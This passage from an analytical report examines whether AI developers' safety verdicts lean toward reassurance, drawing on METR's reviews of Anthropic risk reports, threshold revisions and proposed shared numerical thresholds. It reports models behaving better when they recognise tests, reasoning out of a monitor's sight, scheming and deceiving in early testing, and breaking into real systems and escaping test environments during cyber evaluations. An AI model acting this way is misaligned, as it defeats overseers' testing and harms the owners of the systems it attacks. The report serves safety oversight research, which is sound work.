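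The benefit of layers depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. But if there is also a 1% chance that a single fault has disabled all of them, the chance rises to about 1.1%. Anthropic's gap was a fault of this kind, because the same error turned off both the blocking and the recording that might have revealed the error.

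The developers' reply is stronger for misuse by people than for misaligned models. Testers can imitate a human attacker, and a company can usually withdraw a model or repair a filter after a small failure. A misaligned model, however, might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Anthropic declines in its policy to guarantee that it will always meet its standard for misalignment, because models may become better able "to detect and manipulate testing".

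OpenAI has also accepted part of MIRI's point. In September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of the kind it had paused that summer, ideally a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk used in other dangerous industries. But it called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could easily make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. OpenAI had already resumed its largest run a month before it published these guidelines.

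## Whether the leeway produces reassuring verdicts

A company with leeway could use it to be strict. Critics who suspect that developers mostly use it to reassure the public rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The criteria allow several defensible readings of the same evidence.
2. The developer gains from the milder reading.
3. The developer often settles on a reading after seeing the results.
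4. Nobody with the power to correct the reading does so.

The conclusion is that, in close calls, developers' verdicts are systematically more reassuring than those a disinterested judge would reach on the same evidence. An occasional mistake in the developer's favour would not show this, since honest assessors make such mistakes too.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about defensible readings has strong support. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains an example. Anthropic had concluded that its tests found no evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals of its own, but it never said, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave to change that conclusion.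 The model had misbehaved in some tests, which a stricter reader could have counted as evidence. The premise fails only in clear cases, such as a model that breaks into a hardened network on every attempt.

The developer usually gains from a milder verdict, because it can release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions that annoy customers. This incentive is strongest when crossing a threshold would force a long delay. It was weaker for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic would have needed few precautions beyond those it already had if it had found that the model could replace a junior researcher. A harsh verdict can also benefit the developer, since it advertises a powerful model, and a company that hides a danger risks lawsuits and scandal.

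Several disputed cases are consistent with developers choosing how to interpret a criterion after seeing the results. Anthropic went back to the five employees whose survey answers implied more risk, and it reworded its threshold for novel weapons after conceding that many models met it. xAI exempted a coding model from a limit it had published a week earlier. But these cases attracted attention because they were disputed. Developers also set cut-offs in advance for many tests, and nobody seems to have counted how many verdicts followed from those cut-offs.

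As for correction, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Still, while METR was reviewing a pilot report by Anthropic in 2025, its list of significant problems shrank from six to three and its list of minor ones from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic revised the report. So the premise is right about formal power but too strong if it means that outsiders never change anything.

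### From opportunity to a lean

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that developers have a motive and an opportunity to reach reassuring verdicts. A company might still choose the harsher reading out of conscience or fear of being publicly wrong.

Verdicts can also be biased without anyone being dishonest. Suppose that a criterion has three defensible readings and that, in a close call, each has an independent 50% chance of putting the model over the threshold. An assessor who picks one reading before seeing the results will declare a crossing half the time. A developer that considers all three after seeing the results, and accepts any that clears the model, will declare a crossing only when all three readings show one, which happens (1/2)³ or 12.5% of the time. A developer that declares a crossing when any reading shows one will do so 87.5% of the time.

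In practice, different readings of the same results tend to agree, which narrows the gap. The number of defensible readings therefore limits how far verdicts can lean, but whether they lean toward reassurance depends on the developer's habits.

### When outsiders reviewed the evidence

One way to study those habits is to compare a developer's verdict with an outsider's verdict on the same evidence. Most of the available comparisons come from METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports.

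The 2025 pilot report concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or leaving hidden weaknesses in code. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, other internal documents and interviews with key employees. METR graded 16 of Anthropic's claims, agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down where a monitor could catch it. METR thought this unlikely to create much risk because the model's abilities were limited.

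Anthropic reached the same verdict about Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR again agreed. But it had more trouble with the argument:

| METR's grades | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 |
| Agreed | 14 | 9 |
| Mostly agreed | 2 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Claims with a significant problem in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |

METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Its two major objections were that the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and that Anthropic had very little evidence, mainly a small staff survey, of the upper limit of the model's ability to act alone. METR added that its confidence in the verdict came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

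Anthropic's verdict therefore stayed the same while METR found the reasoning behind it weaker. A developer attached to a reassuring conclusion might well produce this pattern, although the two sets of grades are not strictly comparable. METR graded the pilot report after several rounds of revision, but according to METR (2026), its main review of the Opus 4.6 report covered the version it first received.

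One of Anthropic's mistakes made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was, rather than safer. Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than earlier ones at secretly completing a suspicious task alongside its ordinary work, but it later told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the model probably did worse than reported.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

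The next table combines these three reviews with cases from earlier sections.

| Developer's verdict | Outsider | What the outsider used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: sabotage risk from Opus 4 is very low | METR | Unredacted report, internal documents, interviews | Agreed |
| Anthropic, August 2026: risk from automated research is low | METR | Private report and other internal data | Agreed |
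| OpenAI, September 2026: Astra is Critical for cyberattack | UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests | Agreed |
| Anthropic, February 2026: sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | METR | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Agreed with the conclusion, not with much of the argument |
| Anthropic, February 2026: risk from automated research is very low | METR | Report and other non-public material | Agreed with the conclusion, not the argument |
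| Anthropic, August 2026: misalignment risk is low | Jurkovic and colleagues | Internal report only | Agreed with the conclusion, not the method |
| Meta: a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities | Zach Stein-Perlman | Public documents | Agreed with the conclusion, not the argument |
| Anthropic, August 2026: AI has not yet doubled the pace of research | METR | Private report and other internal data | Disagreed; METR thought a crossing plausible |
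| OpenAI, February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex complies with its framework | The Midas Project | Public documents | Disagreed |

METR accepted Anthropic's rating of the risk all five times. At 95% confidence, five acceptances are compatible with METR rejecting up to 45% of such ratings. This calculation assumes the five cases are independent, but they aren't, because they concern one company and partly the same evidence.

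The direction of the criticism is more suggestive. In all six cases where outsiders rejected the verdict or faulted the argument, their main complaint was that the developer had been more reassuring than was justified. If developers were equally likely to err in either direction, all six complaints would point this way about one time in 64. However, safety reviewers look mainly for overconfidence, and few people would publish a complaint that a company had been too pessimistic. The comparisons therefore give more support to the charge that developers argue poorly for their verdicts than to the charge that they misjudge the level of risk.

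Some verdicts never received such a comparison. Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. A reader commenting on Lovely (2025), *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, complained that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version. Apollo's advice applied only to the early version, so nobody can say whether Apollo would have agreed with the verdict on the version Anthropic released.

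### What came to light later

An accident can show that a developer misjudged its own system. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring it. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

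OpenAI's underestimate was convenient, since monitoring uses computing power. The break-in was also not an isolated failure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks. But underestimates are also the mistakes most likely to make the news. If OpenAI had overestimated the danger of a harmless model and monitored it unnecessarily, the public would probably never have heard about it. A list of accidents will therefore consist mostly of underestimates, even if a company overestimates danger just as often.

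Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and the company found that set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found no other case as severe.

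While preparing to show its data to an outsider, Anthropic discovered that the initial count was too low. Its explanation, that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, is plausible. The much larger search also makes it unlikely that the company was avoiding bad news by then.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents is better evidence of a lean toward reassuring verdicts. One of the complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Mowshowitz reproduces is about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed the incidents to the company's operational security and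 to two problems with the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic noted that it had described both problems in earlier system cards.

Both explanations contain some truth. The models could not have reached those systems without the faulty setup, but they also chose to attack them. In its letter to lawmakers, Anthropic gave the explanation more favorable to its models, although it already knew of the tendencies that supported the other one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. The letter was not a verdict under the safety framework, however, and a company may well not take the same care with both.

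### Criteria that changed as models approached them

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in May 2025 that the company had broken this promise by releasing Opus 4 under Level 3 safeguards without first defining Level 4. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated because a revision in October 2024 had changed what the levels meant. It added that its current policy did state the capability thresholds for Level 4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy did not describe in detail.

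One reader suggested another defence, that the promise perhaps did not yet apply because Anthropic was using the Level 3 safeguards only as a precaution. On that interpretation, a company could put off its obligation by staying uncertain.

Anthropic revised the levels seven months before it released Opus 4, so it was probably not reacting to that model's test results. It disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but did not mention in the main version history that it had removed the promise. More awkwardly, Lovely reports that Anthropic also weakened its security requirements only about a week before the release.

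OpenAI's models were also near a limit when the company removed persuasion from its framework. The first version, from December 2023, barred the release of any model rated above medium in a tracked risk area after safeguards. A year later, OpenAI rated its model o1 medium for persuasion, so a rating one level higher would have barred its release. In April 2025 the company dropped the category and left persuasion to its usage rules and other policies. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, but the 2023 framework had defined catastrophe in much the same way and still included persuasion. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons and long-range autonomy to a list of areas for further research. The change to long-range autonomy contributed to the later dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex.

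| Revision | How close models were | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | o1 had been one level below the limit for release | Looser |
| Anthropic weakens its security requirements, May 2025 | It released Opus 4 about a week later | Looser |
| xAI omits its draft's capability thresholds, August 2025 | Grok 4 had scored above the draft's cyber thresholds | Looser |
| Anthropic drops its undefined cyber threshold, February 2026 | It announced Mythos Preview two months later | Looser |
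| Anthropic rewords its novel weapons threshold, May 2026 | Many models met the old wording if read literally | Narrower |
| Anthropic revises its automated research threshold, by July 2026 | It declared the new threshold met in November | Unclear |

Honest uncertainty could explain the timing of these six revisions, because a developer has little reason to examine a threshold's wording closely until a model comes near it, and may only then notice that the wording is poor. It doesn't as easily explain why five of the six reduced what the company had to do or made it easier for a model to stay below the threshold. A developer that learns more about a danger should sometimes find that its threshold was too high, unless it set its thresholds cautiously low to begin with.

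The table exaggerates the pattern, because critics look for retreats and have less reason to publicise a tightening. Google DeepMind, for example, made its framework stricter in 2026 by adding a lower tracked level. Anthropic wrote an automated research threshold that it declared met four months later, which is evidence against the view that companies revise only to protect themselves. Anthropic openly lists that revision and the one on novel weapons in the contents of its August risk report.

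Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario for the revised threshold on novel weapons, but worries that the threshold now ignores other ways a model could help make such a weapon.

### Developers that reported bad news

Substantial evidence suggests that developers do not always use this leeway to reach reassuring verdicts, including OpenAI's pause over Astra and Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Opus 4. Constantin writes that OpenAI also tightened its controls in June 2026, as its models neared the top level for biology. If developers always chose the mildest defensible reading, they would have waited in all three cases.

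Anthropic's August risk report contains an even more direct counterexample. By Mowshowitz's account, the company's claims about misalignment supported a rating of "very low", but it chose the higher rating of "low" because it had become less certain. It also raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap in its classifiers. However, the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that neither rating rose above "low".

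Replying to Calvin, Amodei made a broader case by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including its aggressive biology filters, its delay of Mythos and its support for California's AI law. He acknowledged that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz doubts that any of the decisions was a scheme, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

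OpenAI's pause in work on Astra is much better evidence of its sincerity than its public warning, because pausing required a sacrifice. A company could have an ulterior motive for announcing that a model is too dangerous to release, since the announcement also advertises the model's capabilities and earns the company credit for restraint. A researcher at OpenAI publicly took pride in the company's caution over Astra. But if OpenAI had wanted only publicity, it could have issued the warning and kept working.

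These cases are limited evidence. With Astra, Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, the company gave an alarming account of the model's abilities and then a reassuring account of the risk that remained after its precautions. Both accounts may have been correct. But if a company finds it easier to argue about safeguards than about ability, it can be candid about ability and still reach a reassuring verdict. Any bias would then appear in its verdicts on safeguards, which outsiders have tested less.

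Mowshowitz's explanation fits both the retreats and the precautions. If a leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects the company to treat a clearly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. Anthropic has done the first with the literal wording of its novel weapons threshold and the second with Mythos Preview.

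If Mowshowitz is right, the formal verdicts follow the company's own sense of danger and do not lean consistently towards release. That would be less worrying than a commercial bias, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good release decisions so far. But a company's sense of danger can fail, as OpenAI's did with the model that broke into Hugging Face, and it is likely to be least reliable when a release is imminent and everyone wants the danger to be small. Mowshowitz therefore wants companies to honour their thresholds even when crossing one seems not to matter, and to demand much stronger reasons before loosening one in response to a pending release. Committing to a threshold in advance is meant to protect a company against its own rationalisations, and it loses that protection if it sets the threshold aside whenever it judges the danger to be small.

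### How researchers measured a lean in drug trials

Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of this funding on studies' results in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

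| Comparison of company-sponsored studies with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50% of independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, about 64% of company-sponsored studies would. The sponsored studies also more often had conclusions that did not match their results, which resembles METR's complaint that Anthropic's arguments did not support its verdicts.

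The usual checks of a trial's quality did not explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment. A sponsor can influence a result in ways those checks miss, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, much as an AI developer can choose a favourable baseline. The ratio does not prove that sponsors caused the whole difference, since companies may also pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work. But it does measure how strongly sponsored trials tend towards favourable results, with a margin of error, and without requiring proof that any particular trial was dishonest.

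Nobody could do the same for AI developers' verdicts yet. Suppose independent assessors would clear 50% of models in close calls and developers clear 63.5%, the same ratio as in the drug studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need roughly 210 verdicts from each group. If both groups judged the same models, several dozen pairs of verdicts might be enough. The table of paired judgements has nine pairs, six of which concern Anthropic.

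Those nine are also far from a random sample. Anthropic invited METR to review its reports, and a company that expects a bad review may never ask for one. Anthropic could have blocked at least one of the reviews, and it revised the 2025 report in response to METR's comments before METR's final grades, which made agreement more likely. Critics working from public documents tend to write about verdicts they already doubt. Selection by the company would hide any bias toward reassuring verdicts, while selection by critics would exaggerate it, and there is no good way to estimate how far the two effects cancel out.

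Drug researchers can also compare many trials that test one treatment and count the same outcome, such as deaths within a year. AI developers use different thresholds from one another, and the outcome they most want to predict is a catastrophe that has not happened. Waiting a year would rarely expose a rating that was too low. If a developer put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the true figure was 1 in 50, it would still have a 98% chance of getting through the year without one.

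## Shared definitions and numerical thresholds

If AI developers shared definitions of danger, outsiders could compare their assessments much as researchers compare drug trials, and a company would have less freedom to choose how to interpret a definition after seeing its results. A complete definition has seven parts, shown here with invented examples for a biological threshold.

| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
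|---|---|---|
| Harm | What counts as a catastrophe | A weapon able to kill more than 1,000 people |
| Actor | Whom the model helps | A science graduate with no training in biology |
| Baseline | What to compare the model with | Textbooks and search engines, without generative AI |
| Test | What people or models have to do | A harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step |
| Testing effort | How hard the testers try | Eight weeks, good tools, and a model that does not refuse |
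| Cut-off | Which result crosses the threshold | A rise of ten percentage points in the success rate |
| Confidence level | How to treat doubt | The model counts as over the threshold unless a 95% interval excludes such a rise |

Testing effort is easy to overlook. On one simulated network, models' performance improved by up to 59% when testers let them process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. Two companies could therefore apply the same cut-off to the same test and reach different conclusions because one allowed more tokens.

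### Expected harm under different kinds of release

The July 2026 paper *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which also compared the companies' wording, proposes common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring each. A company could still set a stricter threshold of its own.

For misuse, the paper takes the extra expected harm, calculated as in the earlier examples of cyberattack, and multiplies it by a factor *s* for how openly the developer releases the model:

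added harm = *s* × Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

*N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm per success. Subscript 1 marks values with the model, and subscript 0 marks values without it. Σ sums over the kinds of attack. The factor *s* is 1 if anyone can use the model online, lower if only vetted customers can, and higher if anyone can download and modify it.

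The cyber example starts from the estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, which the researchers divide among ten kinds of attack. For stolen passwords, they assume 80 million attempts, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $80 billion in all. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed:

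16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The added harm from all ten kinds of attack comes to $67.9 billion a year. Common crimes such as phishing and invoice fraud account for $49.65 billion of it, and attacks by skilled criminals on large companies account for $18 billion. The most sophisticated attackers, including states, add only $0.25 billion because the researchers assume that the model would give them little help.

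| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range if existing cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
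| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from California law. To bring $67.9 billion below that level, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because the law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

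Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses. The $500 billion figure comes from other work, and the 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from Mythos Preview completing 6 of 10 runs on a simulated network. But the researchers chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no evidence for the effect of vetting or filters. If vetting worked only a third as well as they assume, releasing the model to vetted customers would add roughly $1 billion of harm, about the reference level.

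They also apply the model's higher success rates only to the extra attacks. If existing criminals also used the model and succeeded at the same higher rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

The main estimate gives no credit for defence, although a model that finds security flaws can help people fix them. The paper tests this by assuming that defenders' use of AI prevents part of the added harm from common crimes:

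- 25% prevented: $55.5 billion remains
- 50% prevented: $43.1 billion remains
- 75% prevented: $30.7 billion remains

Even if defenders prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, so the researchers conclude that public access is above the reference level in any case. That conclusion is too strong, because defensive AI could also reduce existing cybercrime. If it prevented 14% of the original $500 billion, the savings would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Whether public access to such a model does net harm therefore depends on how much existing cybercrime defensive AI would prevent, which the paper does not estimate.

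The $1 billion level also doesn't separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. By the paper's figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, because the paper assumes it would help just as much with common crimes. A regulator that applied this threshold would restrict nearly every capable chatbot.

### A trigger based on one completed attack

The researchers base their proposed cyber threshold on a simulated attack rather than on the dollar estimate. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed all 32 steps of an attack on a particular simulated corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools. They chose this point because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because any other cut-off, such as success in 5% of runs, would be harder to defend.

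GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed this threshold in April 2026, so Anthropic would have had a formal duty to act even though its own policy had no cyber threshold. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs rather than 6, which would still have crossed the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its 10 runs and would have stayed below the threshold, although OpenAI was already treating it as High.

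The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a verdict does not depend on one lucky run. This adds no protection, because the Clopper–Pearson method it specifies gives a lower end above zero whenever at least one run succeeds. For one success in ten runs, a 95% interval starts at about 0.25%.

The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing it in ten runs and a 99% chance in a hundred. The paper requires testers to fix the number in advance but does not specify it, so a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose a small number.

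The paper also proposes two higher levels, one for models that find and exploit real software flaws and one for models that break into hardened targets on their own. It suggests testing for the first with a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, but sets no cut-off. The best models succeeded on these tasks about 20% of the time.

### Why there is no biological number

The same method produced no threshold for biological weapons. Researchers can check estimates of cybercrime against records of past attacks. Experts can estimate how often people would attempt a sophisticated biological attack, how often they would succeed and how many people would die, but such attacks are so rare that there is almost no data to check those estimates against.

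The available tests also cover too little of the process. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. If an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at planning and a 1% chance of succeeding at everything else, the overall chance is 0.5%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise it only to 1%. Models already do well on tests of knowledge, and on one virology test the best scored about 52%, compared with 22% for experts. But the physical stages have been the main obstacle, and few tests measure how much models help with them. The paper cites evidence that laboratory automation and specialised design tools are starting to make these stages easier.

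Anthropic's trials, in which people work on a task with a model's help, come closest to covering the whole process. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the warning threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. The trials were small and the published figures have no confidence intervals, so this rise and the slight fall with Opus 4.6 may be due to chance.

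The paper therefore describes a threshold for later use. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations. The model would cross the threshold if it raised the chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, in at least 10% of the simulations, provided the help came at the difficult physical stages. The rule is cautious and fairly complete, but nobody has yet collected the estimates it needs.

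### A common measure for AI research

For automated AI research, the paper uses the pace of progress instead of harm. It argues that two differently worded thresholds can describe the same gain. Anthropic's April 2026 version referred to twice the normal pace, which the researchers take to last a year. OpenAI's top level requires five times the 2024 pace for "several months", which they take to mean three. The progress beyond the normal trend is then equal:

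- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months
- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

The proposal uses OpenAI's version as the common floor because reaching it requires a more capable model. An assessor would take two of a company's leading models, released at least three months apart, and divide the difference in their scores on a capability index by the time between their releases. If the result were at least five times the rate of a fixed past trend, the company would have crossed the threshold.

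Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier trend of about 16.4, so the company had not crossed the floor.

This measure is easy to check but very permissive. Anthropic declared its own threshold met in November 2026, when METR judged its progress to be about twice as fast as before, far short of five times. A company could also progress at twice the old pace indefinitely without reaching the floor. After three years, it would have made 36 extra months of progress, three times the amount that makes the two thresholds equivalent.

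Developers could also affect the result by choosing when to release a model. If a new model scored 25 points more than one released 100 days earlier, the pace would be 5.6 times the trend. Releasing the new model 20 days later would reduce that to 4.6 times. The researchers recognise this problem and suggest that auditors may need to see models before release.

### What existing shared texts settle

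California already has a legal definition of catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

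The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has a nearly identical definition, though it specifies that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both states changed their casualty thresholds before finalizing their laws. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft with a threshold of more than 100 people, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original New York figure as 100 or more. An incident that killed 75 people would have met the final thresholds but not the earlier ones. Legislators could not have determined the right number by measurement, because they were deciding how much harm the public should regard as a catastrophe.

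The laws define the baseline for information more clearly than most company frameworks do. They exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (the kind of general-purpose model these companies build). A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. But the laws cover much less cybercrime than the $67.9 billion estimate does, since they leave out small frauds and probably most attacks that a human criminal supervises. They also set no probability at which a risk becomes "material" and let each developer choose its own capability thresholds.

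The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) identified a consensus that a model becomes concerning when it "significantly" enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources. It acknowledged that the members had not agreed on what "significantly" meant, which baseline to use, or how much evidence was enough.

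Its list of the members' thresholds also shows how a definition can lose detail. In May 2025, Anthropic defined its threshold for people with a basic scientific background by comparing the model with the online resources available in 2023 and assuming that the attackers had funding and up to a year. By July 2026, the corresponding threshold had no stated baseline.

The texts fix different parts of a definition.

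| Part | California and New York laws | Frontier Model Forum's biological threshold | Cyber trigger in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Biological threats" of no stated scale | None stated |
| Actor | Anyone, for weapons; the model itself, for cyberattacks | People with limited scientific expertise | The model itself |
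| Baseline | Public sources other than AI models, for information | "Other available resources" | None needed |
| Test | Left to the developer | Several kinds suggested | A 32-step simulated attack |
| Testing effort | Left to the developer | None stated | 100 million tokens and fixed tools; number of runs open |
| Cut-off | "Expert-level assistance", for weapons | "Significantly" | One completed run |
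| Confidence level | "Foreseeable and material" | Left open | In effect, one success is enough |

Nothing connects the cyber trigger's test to the harm that the laws specify. Completing the simulated attack does not establish that a model could do $1 billion of damage in one incident, and a model that fails to complete it might still be able to do that much damage in some other way.

A second industry report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), notes that developers have no standard numerical definition of catastrophe. Governments' definitions also differ. The UK's National Risk Register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, while the US emergency management agency refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties" without giving a number.

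Standards for other industries also require an estimate of likelihood. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000 and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. Under such standards, an organisation should decide how it will measure the severity and likelihood of harm, and how it will combine them. The AI frameworks seldom connect a capability to a likelihood, so it is unclear, for example, whether OpenAI's High level represents the same risk in biology as in cyberattack. In aviation, by contrast, the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

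General standards do not supply such a number for AI. A developer could follow ISO 31000 carefully and still choose a very high limit, though it would have to state and justify that limit. Ziosi and colleagues also found that the AI frameworks include useful practices missing from general standards, such as early warning signs that lead to deeper testing.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Signatories must set criteria for deciding whether each major risk is acceptable. These criteria normally consist of measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also allow a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, and must not proceed if a risk is unacceptable.

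Requiring an unreached tier is useful because it makes a developer describe the next level of danger before a model reaches it. But the code lets the developer choose the tiers and the size of the margin. Anthropic failed to establish its own sixfold margin, which suggests that a margin may be hard to justify even when a company has chosen a number.

### Objections to fixed numbers

Once a definition names a test, developers have a reason to prepare for it. If the test measures dangerous abilities, a low score is convenient, and a developer could get one by using weak tools or training the model to refuse the tasks. A model might also behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often.

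Testers can respond by keeping the tasks secret, changing them between rounds, and using a version of the model that does not refuse. However, other researchers cannot repeat a test if its tasks are secret. The one-completed-run rule also helps, because a completed attack shows that the model has the ability. Even if a developer's weak attempt fails, another tester can still show that the model has crossed the threshold.

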